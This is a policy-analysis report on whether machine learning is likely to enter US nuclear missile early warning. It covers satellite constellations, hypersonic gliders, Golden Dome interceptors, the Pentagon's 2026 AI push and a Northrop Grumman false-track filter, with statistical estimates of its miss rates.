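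These two constellations now get most of the money. For fiscal 2027, the Space Force requested about $3.56 billion for low orbit and $1.41 billion for medium orbit, according to OKDiario. Together, that is more than three times the request for Next-Gen OPIR. Spending has also grown quickly. In June 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported GAO's finding that five missile-warning and tracking programmes would cost $24.77 billion over five years, or just under $5 billion a year. The fiscal 2027 requests total about $6.5 billion, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same work.

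The low-orbit programme is late too. The SDA first planned to launch Tranche 1, its first large operational batch, from September 2024, but postponed the start several times, as Albon reports in *Space Development Agency delays next launch amid supply chain woes* (2025). The third launch, in July 2026, brought the total in orbit to 63, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026). Some of these satellites relay data instead of watching for missiles. A fourth launch, of 21 relay satellites, slipped from 5 October to 10 October at the earliest. However, Jewett reports in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026) that after a slow start, tests of the satellites launched in July were going much faster.

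It is hard to predict when the whole network will work. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a January review of the low-orbit programme, urged the SDA to be more realistic about its risks. The accompanying summary (GAO, 2026) notes that the Pentagon relies on its contractors' separate schedules and has none for the whole system, so it is difficult to work out how one delay affects the rest. According to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks* (2026), the Pentagon accepted five of GAO's recommendations and part of another, while the SDA disputed some of the assessment.

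The laser links between satellites are one unresolved risk. A satellite in low orbit is often out of sight of any ground station, so it has to relay its data through other satellites. The Cipher Brief cites a February 2025 GAO finding that the Pentagon had not fully demonstrated these links in space.

Delays are common in Pentagon programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some of the costliest were postponing milestones, and SatNews' *GAO Report Cites $11 Billion Cost Overruns and Launch Delivery Bottlenecks* (2026) applies the finding to the Space Force. If growing volumes of data create a need for machine learning, it will probably arise later than the original schedules implied.

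### From new satellites to learned software

More sensitive sensors pick up more objects. Raytheon claims its new payloads are more sensitive than older infrared systems, which should help them detect missiles whose motors burn dimly or briefly. But they will also pick up more faint heat sources that are not missiles. Even the old DSP sensors picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

More satellites also create the task of combining their detections. A geosynchronous satellite can watch a missile from one position until its motor burns out, but a low-orbit satellite passes overhead in minutes. Several low-orbit satellites may therefore have to follow one missile in turn, and software has to match their separate detections to the same object.

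The number of possible matches grows much faster than the number of satellites. If four satellites observe the same region and each reports ten hot spots, there are six pairs of satellites with 100 possible matches each (10 × 10), or 600 in all. With 20 satellites, there are 190 pairs and 19,000 possible matches, about 32 times as many. The number of possible matches for *n* satellites that each report *k* hot spots is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*².

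No crew could make these comparisons by hand, and hiring more people would not help much. Each operator could watch a smaller region, but somebody would still have to combine their judgements in the roughly three minutes before the first confidence rating in Blair's timeline. Software has to reduce thousands of possible matches to a few tracks before people become involved, and a learned model is one way to do this.

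Replacing the ground software makes such a model easier to install. In an old program, the rules for sorting tracks may be so interdependent with the rest of the code that changing them means retesting the whole system. Modular software consists of separate parts with fixed inputs and outputs. If FORGE works this way, an engineer could replace the part that labels hot spots without changing the part that displays them. The new part might be quick to write, but people would still have to test and approve it for use in nuclear warning, which could take far longer.

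STRATCOM regards digital modernisation as a route to machine learning. In his March 2025 testimony, which Hays reproduces, General Cotton said that the command could use its new digital engineering tools to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He also said that it needed data scientists with expertise in AI. Both statements imply that STRATCOM still had work to do before it could adopt machine learning. Cotton was speaking of nuclear systems in general, so his statements are only indirect evidence about early warning.

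Training a model also requires recorded examples, and the warning satellites collect them constantly. Ten missiles a shift is within Hayes's range for quiet shifts at Buckley. At that rate, with two shifts a day, even a quiet year would add more than 7,000 examples. Analysts can label these recordings once they know what each object was. But the recordings cover ordinary launches, not a large nuclear attack.

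The purchasing schedule may matter more than any of these technical changes. The Space Force and its predecessors kept DSP satellites in service for 56 years, whereas the SDA plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years and replace each tranche about five years after launch. Satellites that reached orbit in 2026 would need replacing around 2031, before this report's 2032 deadline for judging the prediction. If officials leave machine learning out of one tranche and its ground software, contractors will soon have another chance to offer it and officials another chance to include it.

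But frequent replacement can also make machine learning harder to use, because a model trained on recordings from one sensor may misread data from a more sensitive one, in which the same glare or rocket plume will look different. Each new generation of satellites could therefore make some of the stored data less useful. Engineers can retrain the model or simulate what the new sensor will record, but they may have to put a new satellite into service before they have enough real data from it.

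### Other ways to handle the data

Much of the matching problem is geometry, which does not require machine learning. If two satellites have detected the same object, their lines of sight must pass very close to each other, so a written rule can reject most of the 19,000 possible matches almost instantly. Since the 1960s, engineers have tracked moving objects with the Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Faster computers running these methods could handle much more data. SpaceWar reports that the new payloads already contain "algorithms" for detecting missile launches, but the word covers both written rules and learned models.

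Machine learning is more useful where physics doesn't settle the answer. Geometry can establish that two satellites are observing the same faint object, but it may not show whether the object is a fire, a patch of glare or a missile that burns dimly. The growth of data is therefore a stronger argument for using machine learning to filter data than to combine sensors, even though the numbers for combining sensors are more dramatic.

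More data need not mean more work for crews either, because their workload depends on how many tracks are doubtful. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume from one angle but not from another, so a second satellite can help to rule it out. A more sensitive sensor can also follow a missile for longer and show its path more clearly. The new satellites could therefore send down many more detections and still leave crews with fewer doubtful tracks. There appear to be no public figures on how many doubtful tracks the satellites will produce or how many people will be on shift to judge them. Judging by Hayes's numbers, wars seem to have a large effect on the workload whatever sensors are in orbit.

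Cost is not a convincing reason to keep crews small either. If 200 more operators cost $200,000 each per year, the Space Force would pay $40 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of what early warning cost in 2025. The extra operators would help most with work that people can divide up, such as checking tracks from different regions during a war. They would help less when a crew has three minutes to assess a single ambiguous track, but it is not clear that a learned model would do better.

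A replacement programme can also reproduce what the old system did. Managers who are short of time have good reason to reuse designs that work. BAE Systems, for example, adapted hardware from the geosynchronous satellites for the polar ones, and said this helped the programme meet its schedule. GAO warned in 2025 that the geosynchronous programme had "no buffer" before its first launch, which makes it poorly suited to trying a new kind of software. Engineers could add a learned model to the ground system later, but by then the existing rules might be working well enough.

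Sometimes the replacement fails altogether. In April 2026, the Space Force cancelled OCX, a new ground system for its GPS satellites. According to The Vanguard USA, OCX was about ten years late and its cost had risen from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion. The Space Force is now paying to upgrade the older ground system instead. GPS is not part of missile warning, but the case shows that the service may keep old software running after spending billions on its successor. The same could happen in early warning, which would remove one of the easier routes for machine learning. Engineers could still add a learned filter to the old system if they found a place where it fits.

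## Do faster weapons and rival states add to the pressure?

Besides modernisation, which is a domestic reason to want machine learning, Rautenbach relies on two pressures from abroad: missiles that are harder to follow than ballistic ones, and rival states that are investing in AI. The new missiles make warning harder, but mainly for reasons other than speed, and the demand for split-second processing comes mostly from missile defence. Supporters of military AI nevertheless often combine the two pressures into a race in which weapons get faster and warning has to keep up.

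### Gliders and the radar horizon

Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound. Ordinary ICBM warheads already fly much faster than that, so the new feature is the flight path. In a boost-glide missile, a large rocket accelerates a glider, which then flies unpowered through the upper atmosphere and can turn. A ballistic warhead coasts through space on a path that computers can predict soon after the motor burns out. For a glider, the same early data give a launch point and a heading, but not enough to predict its target reliably. Manoeuvring warheads on ballistic missiles are easier to predict because they steer only near the end of their flight.

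A glider also flies low, and the curve of the Earth blocks a radar's view of low objects. For a radar at sea level, an object comes into view at a distance of

d = √(2Rh + h²)

where R is the radius of the Earth (6,371 km) and h is the object's altitude. This is Pythagoras's theorem. At the horizon, the line of sight meets the Earth's radius at a right angle, so d² = (R + h)² − R².

| Object | Altitude | Speed | Comes into view at | Time until it reaches the radar |
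|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast glider | 40 km | 5 km/s | 715 km | 2.4 minutes |
| Slower glider | 37 km | 3.5 km/s | 688 km | 3.3 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 7 km/s | 3,707 km | 8.8 minutes |

A radar beside the target would therefore have about six minutes less to track the fast glider than the warhead. The example assumes that the radar has a clear view and enough power, and that each object flies straight towards it at a constant speed. In reality, the warhead falls along a curve, while the glider slows down and then dives. The atmosphere also bends radar beams slightly, which could let the radar detect the glider up to about 15 percent further away.

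The radar's position matters more than any of this. A radar 2,000 km in front of the target would detect the fast glider nearly seven minutes sooner, if the glider passed close enough. The American radars in Greenland and Britain are well forward, but a glider may be able to fly around them.

Infrared satellites can detect the launch of both hypersonic gliders and ballistic missiles, because both need a large rocket, so gliders need not shorten the total warning time. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider based on an experimental American one and compared it with ballistic missiles launched on the same rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider was modestly faster than a ballistic missile on its usual high arc but slower than one on a flatter, "depressed" path. Atmospheric drag slows gliders so much that one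 starting at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km. A state that wanted to give the United States as little warning as possible could therefore do better with a ballistic missile on a depressed path.

It is less clear whether satellites can follow the glider after its rocket burns out. Air friction heats the glider, and Tracy and Wright calculated that SBIRS could detect this heat for nearly the whole glide. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, found that this calculation assumed an unrealistic flight angle and overestimated the heating. They estimate that a glider at 6 km/s emits about 22 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of brightness in one direction), compared with 370 in the earlier paper. The estimated detection threshold for SBIRS is 6. The satellites should therefore still detect the glider, but it would be about four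 times as bright as the threshold instead of 60 times, and it dims as it slows.

The threshold is an outside estimate, based on a 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite similar to SBIRS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* also reports an analyst's view that a glider's heat fades after launch and is hard to pick out against the Earth. This difficulty is the best technical reason to use machine learning against gliders. Finding a faint moving source against a cluttered background is a filtering problem, and written rules may discard the source along with the glare.

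If a glider avoided the forward radars, radar might confirm the attack only two or three minutes before impact, instead of around the middle of the flight. Leaders would have to rely on infrared alone for almost the entire flight, and confirmation by two independent kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology) would come too late to help. A learned model might make the infrared track look more certain, but it would not supply the independent check that radar provides.

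According to a Pentagon report cited by Aerospace America, China launched an orbital glider in July 2021 that flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes, over three times as long as an ordinary ICBM flight. Such a weapon gives leaders more time, but it could approach from the south, where the radars built to face Russia are of little use.

### Decoys, salvos and attribution

In space, a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the decoy more. Software therefore has to tell them apart by small differences in temperature, size or the way they tumble. Machine learning might be good at this, but developers would need realistic examples of an enemy's decoys to train it.

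Solving this problem matters much less for nuclear warning than for missile defence, where officers must identify the warheads to aim interceptors at them. Satellites detect the rockets before they release any decoys, and a president who knows that 50 ICBMs are on their way does not need to know which of the 500 objects in space are warheads.

Large salvos also affect the two jobs differently. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which argues for a national shield, cites estimates that Russia has 330 ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles, and China 460 ICBMs. If 300 missiles rose within five minutes, a crew would have one second for each. No crew could examine them all, but a few dozen clear tracks would be enough to establish that an attack was under way. Glare is unlikely to imitate 300 rockets at once, but a computer fault could, as the test scenario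 of 1979 showed. Adding a learned model would give crews one more possible source of such faults to consider.

A mixed salvo is harder to interpret. Some missiles might carry nuclear warheads and others conventional ones, and some might be heading for warships while others threaten missile silos. Infrared sensors and radars measure heat, shape and motion, which do not reveal what is inside a warhead, so more training data would not help a model tell nuclear warheads from conventional ones.

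Attribution, or working out who fired a missile, is usually easy for launches from land, because satellites can locate them. The location of a launch from the open ocean does not show who owns the submarine. A machine-learning model might recognise the type of missile from how the brightness of its motor changes over time, but a new type would be missing from its training data. Naval intelligence might be a better guide to who fired.

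Identification can fail even when detection works. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes two cases. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning, and killed three American soldiers. In December 2023, drones flew over a base in Virginia for 17 consecutive nights, and the base detected them but could not establish their purpose. Drones are very different from ICBMs, but these cases show that faster detection does not settle what an object is or why it is there.

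### How much time could machine learning return?

Machine learning can shorten the time between a detection and a judgement about it, but it can't change how long a missile takes to arrive. Blair's timeline leaves about three minutes between the first detection and the first confidence rating, so even a perfect, instant model could save at most that much. If the remaining steps before the president's deliberation also happened three minutes earlier, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, which would be a real gain.

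The likely gain is much smaller. Software already processes the detections, so people probably spend most of the three minutes looking at the tracks, talking to each other and agreeing on a rating. A model could save that time only by replacing their judgement or by making them quicker to accept its rating. Officers would also still have to reach the president and advisers such as the secretary of defense, which warning software does not speed up. There appear to be no public measurements of how much time a machine-learning model saves in missile warning.

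Senior officers often speak of far shorter times. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, wants an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds. If a president has seven minutes, one second is only about 0.2 percent of that time, so a millisecond response is useful only if a machine has to act on the track, such as by firing an interceptor.

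### Golden Dome's demand for tracks

Golden Dome is the planned American defence against missile attacks on the homeland. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and in May put its cost at $175 billion. *Nuo kosminių lazerių iki DI* (2026), an article on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, contrasts this with a Congressional Budget Office estimate of more than $500 billion for a limited set of space-based interceptors alone.

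The hurry is due to the interceptors. To hit a missile while its motor is burning, an interceptor already in orbit has to reach it within minutes. If the motor burns for four minutes and a satellite detects it after one, an interceptor averaging 4 km/s could travel 720 km in the three minutes left. If software and officers took 30 seconds to confirm the track and choose an interceptor, the reach would fall to 600 km and the area within reach would shrink by about 30 percent. Although such a delay hardly matters to a president, it would be very expensive here because the Pentagon would need more interceptors to cover the same launch sites.

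The programme's managers want AI for this reason. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* announces agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with twelve companies, and a demonstration by 2028. It says that existing defences, new tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that people could approve everything in peacetime, but automation would increase as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, agree that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in time. They object that nobody has decided who would judge that the threat had accelerated, or what the system should do with a track that might be a launch or debris.

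Automation does not require machine learning. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, without human approval, because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules in advance. ExecutiveBiz describes a similar idea in the US Army, which wants AI in Golden Dome but expects to program points at which the software must return a decision to a person. Written rules might handle much of the work that must be done in seconds, while machine learning is more likely to be needed to distinguish warheads from decoys, or a dim glider from the background.

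Golden Dome matters for nuclear warning because the two will share sensors. Lrytas lists SBIRS and the upgraded early-warning radars among the systems that now detect and track possible threats. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) infers that Next-Gen OPIR and the Tracking Layer, the planned low-orbit constellation, will be part of Golden Dome. The Space Development Agency provided stronger evidence in July 2026, when it announced about $1.75 billion for 36 more satellites that will add warning, tracking and missile-defence sensors to the Tracking Layer. According to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle DoD needs acquisition reform AI official* (2026), the agency plans for the network to cover the globe from 2029 and is developing sensors precise enough to aim interceptors.

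A learned model could therefore enter nuclear warning through missile defence. Engineers might build it to track missiles quickly for interceptors, and the ground software might then pass its labels to the warning crews. Firing an interceptor at sun glare wastes money, so a designer might reasonably accept many false tracks in order to miss few missiles. The same setting could be dangerous in a system that alerts the president. Sharing a sensor makes it easier to share a model, but the military could still keep separate thresholds or separate software for the two uses. It already manages a similar conflict between theatre and strategic warning.

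Golden Dome might also create much less demand for tracking software that uses machine learning than its supporters expect. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* reports a request of $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027, 98 percent of which depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the awards so far have bought interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule connecting a sensor to a weapon and no test of such a rule. This may be slightly too harsh, since La Nación reports that the Pentagon has set up a consortium for command and control. Still, if the money runs out before the government buys the software, the demand could fade.

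If the shield goes ahead, Russia and China may respond with more missiles and better decoys. Warning systems would then have more data to process, which might persuade the United States to automate further. This is one of the few ways competition would create a practical need for machine learning rather than just a fear of being without it.

### Competition with China and Russia

The fear is still influential. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, announced what it calls AI acceleration. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists three memoranda on 9 January and a speech by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 January. In the main memorandum, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks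 of imperfect alignment".

It also gave every combatant command, including STRATCOM, 30 days to name at least three AI projects and appoint an officer to lead AI integration. A new board can waive requirements that are not set by law, managers who buy AI must insist on modular systems, and exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to build AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions.

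None of this is an order to put machine learning into nuclear warning. The memorandum does not mention nuclear forces or early warning, though it refers to a classified annex that might cover them. STRATCOM could meet its quota with projects in logistics or planning. The requirement that troops get the newest commercial models within 30 days of release also has little to do with a filter for hot spots, which engineers would train on military recordings.

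Under the strategy, programme managers who decline to use machine learning may have to justify the delay, whereas previously those who wanted to use it had to justify the risk. This makes integration more likely even where the benefit is modest, particularly for less visible jobs such as filtering. The strategy is weaker evidence that machine learning will be used for attack assessment, where the commanders responsible have their own reasons to be careful.

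The memorandum claims that the United States already has a lead, which the military must build on, and it names neither China nor Russia. So it doesn't quite express a fear of falling behind, either. A state can use competition as an argument whether it needs to catch up or to stay ahead. That makes competition a persistent motive, but a poor guide to what any particular system needs.

Competition also gives states less reason to add machine learning to warning systems than to weapons. If China builds a better missile, American forces may be in more danger, but the United States loses nothing if China builds a better filter for sun glare. It may even be safer, because China is less likely to respond to a false alarm. Johnson takes the opposing view in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, arguing that better command and warning systems could outweigh a difference in the size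 of arsenals and put the less capable side at a disadvantage. His argument is more convincing for systems that find an enemy's missiles before launch or direct a war than for those that only recognise a launch.

States do not always base military purchases on need, though. Tracy and Wright attribute American interest in hypersonic weapons partly to the defence bureaucracy's habits of protecting budgets and avoiding inferiority in any class of weapon. The same habits could lead to machine learning in early warning whether or not it saves time. CNAS's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020) warns that such adoption could itself accelerate an arms race. Each side would have to guess at the other's secret systems and would probably overestimate them.

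### The case that faster warning is worth little

A state has a secure second-strike force if enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. The United States has submarines at sea that an enemy cannot reliably find. Because they would survive with or without an extra minute of warning, that minute has almost no value for retaliation by submarine, and the state can wait until it is sure. On this view, the sensible response to faster weapons is to make fewer decisions depend on speed.

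Johnson expects a state that considers its second-strike forces vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps China, to be more inclined to automate its nuclear forces. He also thinks automation might attract authoritarian governments that want to keep control within a small circle. If he is right, the pressure is strongest in states that lack the best data. North Korea, for example, has no known warning satellites of its own, so it would have few recordings with which to train a model. Johnson is also writing mainly about automated forces and launch arrangements, which a state could build with simple rules rather than machine learning.

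For the United States, the argument holds for its submarines, but its silo-based missiles and bombers still depend on warning. As long as the government wants to be able to get them off the ground in time, its planners will value every minute. The president also has to survive, or pass authority to someone who has, before the submarines can receive an order. So in Chambers and colleagues' worst case for decision time, an attack on the national leadership, quick warning could matter even to a state with invulnerable submarines.

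The US government does not seem to regard the survival of its nuclear forces as settled. Trump's 2025 order, which the Atlantic Council quotes, says that one purpose of the shield is to guarantee the country's "secure second-strike capability". This might reflect real doubt about whether the forces would survive, or it might just be a respectable reason for a popular project. Either way, officials who write such orders are unlikely to turn down faster warning on the grounds that submarines make it unnecessary.

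A state that intends to ride out an attack still has good reason to want fewer false alarms, because one can lead it to disperse bombers or raise its alert level, which a rival may misread. If machine learning could reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, having a secure second-strike force would be no reason to refuse it. But such a force would remove the excuse for installing a model before anyone had established that it worked.

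## How well does machine learning work on missile-warning data?

The best public evidence concerns filtering, the simplest job in early warning. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman has built a machine-learning filter for the SBIRS warning satellites. In a test on real recordings, it reportedly removed most of the false tracks without losing a missile. This is a good result, but the only sources for it are the company and the Space Force office that proposed the filter. They have not published the details of the test, and it is unclear whether crews have ever used the software.

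### A filter between the tracker and the crew

*Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes how the project, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, began. In 2022 Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites and ground systems, held a staff competition for ideas that would help if the service had to fight that night. Anita McCorvey, whose office maintained the existing warning satellites, won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of what early warning cost in 2025. McCorvey said the prize let her avoid the Pentagon's "arduous" budget cycle, so a project like this can start without its own budget line.

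The existing SBIRS software still finds the hot spots and joins them into tracks. The new filter then examines dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the event as real or false in real time. Engineers developed it from operational logs, which Northrop Grumman's product page *Ground Systems* describes as archived real and false SBIRS tracks.

A hot spot that stays level at an altitude of 12 km and moves at a steady 500 metres per second is probably a jet using its afterburner. A missile passing through that altitude might have a similar speed, but it would be climbing and accelerating. A programmer could write a rule for this case, but a rule would be harder to write if several features gave weak, conflicting evidence.

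Because the filter works on finished tracks, engineers can add it without changing the older processing software. For the same reason, it cannot recover a missile that the older software failed to track, so the warning system could still miss a launch even if the filter were perfect.

Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the filter classifies as false. According to Sodders, the aim was to reduce the number of false events that operators have to look at. But John Stengel, the Northrop director responsible for the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in early 2024 that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator, who would decide. In Stengel's version, the crew sees as many tracks as before, sorted by the software, and can correct its mistakes. Hiding the rejected tracks would save more work, but the crew could not notice a missile among them.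 Whether the software hides or marks these tracks may matter more for safety than the exact percentage of false tracks removed.

Stengel also said that when foreign militaries change their weapons, engineers have to add examples of the new ones to the training data. Each round of training produces a slightly different model, so testing the original version gives only partial assurance about later ones.

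### The proof of concept

The test used more than 100,000 real and false tracks. Sodders reports that the filter could cut false missile tracks by 80 percent "without discarding any real-world events". Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* applies this figure to the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. The result may not hold for the SBIRS sensors in highly elliptical orbits.

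Northrop Grumman gives a lower figure, a 70 percent cut in false tracks, and calls the software a "concept". That would leave 50 percent more false tracks than an 80 percent cut. The company's page is undated, so the figure could be an early estimate or a later, more cautious one.

The test used real recordings, which is its main strength because much of the academic research on related problems relies on simulations. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't check how the engineers got zero misses. If they adjusted the filter's threshold until every real track in the sample passed, zero misses were guaranteed. In a stricter test, they would set the threshold first and then run the filter on new tracks, preferably from a later year. Sodders does not say which method they used.

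### What an 80 percent cut would do

According to Sodders, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 "false alarms", which this report calls false tracks, for every real event. At that ratio, one track in 1,201 is real, or 0.08 percent. Cutting false tracks by 80 percent would leave 240 for each real one, so one track in 241 would be real, or 0.41 percent.

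After filtering, the share of tracks that are real missiles is five times higher, but nearly every remaining track is still false, so a crew could not treat a track as a probable missile just because it passed the filter.

The reduction in work would be more noticeable. If all 6,500 events reach the crew and a shift lasts 12 hours, operators judge about 108 events per shift, or one every seven minutes. After the cut, they would judge about 22, or one every 33 minutes. This gain depends on hiding the rejected tracks, or at least letting operators spend much less time on them.

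The ratio of 1,200 to one is doubtful. Combined with 6,500 events a month, it implies only about five real launches a month, or 65 a year. More rockets than that put satellites into orbit each year, although the Space Force may not count those. Around 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a colonel's estimate of more than 300 missile events and 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year. Hayes's figures for quiet shifts at Buckley imply thousands of missiles a year.

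These sources may be counting different things. For instance, the 1,200 might include tracks that the older software discards before anyone looks at them. The number of real events is not public, so the rows below are illustrations. The last row combines ten missiles per shift, from Hayes's range, with the monthly total in Sodders.

| Basis for the estimate | Real events a year | False tracks per real event | After an 80% cut | Real share, before and after |
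|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodders | 65 | 1,200 | 240 | 0.08% → 0.41% |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 300 | 33 | 7 | 3% → 13% |
| Hayes, with the monthly total in Sodders | 7,300 | 10 | 2 | 9% → 34% |

The filter performs equally well in every row, but it would help operators much more in some rows than in others. In the first row, they would still spend almost all their time on false tracks, while in the last, a third of the tracks they examined would be real missiles.

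### What zero misses can establish

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still miss something later. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* real tracks without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 95 percent confidence, the true miss rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one miss in the test.

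If the 100,000 tracks contained one real event for every 1,200 false ones, about 83 were real, and the upper limit on the filter's miss rate is 3.6 percent. If the engineers used more real tracks from the archive, say 1,000, the limit falls to 0.3 percent. The true rate could be much lower than either limit, but to establish that it is below one in 10,000, the filter would have to pass about 30,000 real tracks without a miss. Collecting that many would take about four years at 7,300 real events a year, or more than 450 years at 65 a year.

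The formula also assumes, not quite correctly, that future missiles resemble the ones in the test and that each test track is an independent trial. A thousand launches might involve only 20 types of missile, and launches of the same type look alike. For a new type of missile, the number of types tested may be a better guide than the number of tracks, and with 20 types the limit is about 14 percent.

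Even a miss rate of 3.6 percent would not hide a large attack. If an enemy launched 300 missiles, the filter would discard about 11 and pass about 289. If a single missile were launched, perhaps by accident or without authorisation, the filter would have a 3.6 percent chance of discarding it before the crew saw it, though radar might still detect it later in its flight.

If the filter's mistakes were independent, the chance of missing both missiles in a two-missile attack would be about 0.13 percent. But if both missiles were of the same type and flew similar paths, whatever made the filter reject one would probably make it reject the other. The danger from a missed track is therefore greatest in small attacks and with unfamiliar missiles.

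### Did it enter service in 2025?

The Space Force expected the software to receive operational acceptance, or formal approval for use, by the second quarter of fiscal 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim likewise reported that it would start operating in the SBIRS ground stations in 2025. There appears to be no public announcement that this happened.

On 25 April 2025, Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of an SBIRS upgrade for mobile ground stations, which is a separate programme. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted a delivery of FORGE, the new ground software, which may have made improving the old system less worthwhile.

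The Space Force publicised the project warmly during development but has said nothing about it since. This is only mild evidence of a delay or a change of plan, because a $5.4 million software upgrade is small and the military may prefer not to discuss how its warning filters work. The filter's status is unknown, so it should not count as a completed case of integration.

There also appears to be no published comparison between the filter and a trained crew. A Space Force profile, DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, claims that one operator of a mobile warning system beat an automated task "100% of the time", improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. It is unclear from the profile whether the automation uses machine learning, and the profile is a publicity piece about one unusually good operator. Still, the filter's value depends on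 how it compares with operators like her, which the percentage of false tracks removed does not measure.

### Other infrared research

Error rates for models that recognise missile plumes from satellites are hard to find in the open literature, probably because the recordings are secret. The task is also technically difficult. According to *Investigating Detectability of Infrared Radiation Based on Image Evaluation for Engine Flame* (2019), a rocket plume appears as a small, dim target, the atmosphere absorbs part of its radiation, and the Earth's own radiation interferes with the rest. The objects left in space after the motor burns out are even harder to recognise. *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects* (2016) reports that even fairly large ones fill only a single pixel at a range of about 100 km. Software then cannot use their shape and must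 rely largely on how the brightness of that pixel changes over time.

*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes the system closest to the work of a warning crew. The system combines a classifier for infrared satellite data, a filter for false data, a tool that compares a track with past ones, and a tool that recommends further data to the analyst. The researchers trained it on synthetic data and evaluated it with six Space Force satellite operators. A test with six people can show whether such a tool is usable, but it is too small to show how often the tool would mislead a crew in rare cases.

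Error rates are available for the much easier problem of recognising bright flames in the exhaust of a rocket engine on a test stand, where such a flame is a sign of damage inside the engine. The model in *Application of Gaussian SVM Flame Detection Model* (2025) missed the flame in 511 of 35,613 images that had one (1.4 percent) and reported a flame in 885 of 22,190 that did not (4 percent). The images were real, but some came from the same test only milliseconds apart, so there were far fewer independent trials than images.

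The model's overall accuracy was about 97.6 percent, but more than 60 percent of the images contained a flame. With the same error rates and 1,200 false tracks for every real one, it would pass about 48 false tracks for each missile, so only 2 percent of its reports would be correct. Accuracy is a misleading measure at that ratio, because a program that labelled every track false would be right 99.9 percent of the time and miss every missile.

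Detecting wildfires from orbit poses the same difficulty, because very few pixels in an infrared image contain a fire. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) therefore uses average precision, which tracks what share of a model's detections are correct as researchers lower the threshold to catch more fires. A model gets no credit for correctly ignoring empty ground. Northrop's two figures, for missed missiles and false tracks removed, are likewise more informative than a single accuracy score.

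The wildfire researchers first trained their model to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled images, then trained it on labelled fires. The final model takes up less than a megabyte, small enough to run on a satellite. A missile filter on board could save time, but if the satellite sent down only the data the filter passed, nobody on the ground could check the rest.

Other civilian work has been less successful. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reports that false signals had so far prevented fully automated detection of gas plumes in routine use. A gas plume is much fainter than a rocket motor, so missile warning may be easier in this respect. But researchers can often visit a suspected gas leak or fire to check the model's detections, and they can publish their data. Developers of missile-warning filters have fewer ways to check their labels,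 and outsiders have almost none.

### Warheads, decoys and radar

Much more research has been published on radar. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review, cites more than 150 works. Most of this research is about telling warheads from decoys, which is mainly a missile-defence problem, but it is the best open evidence on how well machine learning works on military radar data.

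One method identifies warheads by how they move. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* (2021) explains that a warhead spins to keep its course and wobbles slightly, like a top, while decoys and debris tumble. These motions slightly change the frequency of the radar echo, an effect called micro-Doppler, and a model can learn the resulting patterns. The method would be less reliable against a decoy built to spin like a warhead.

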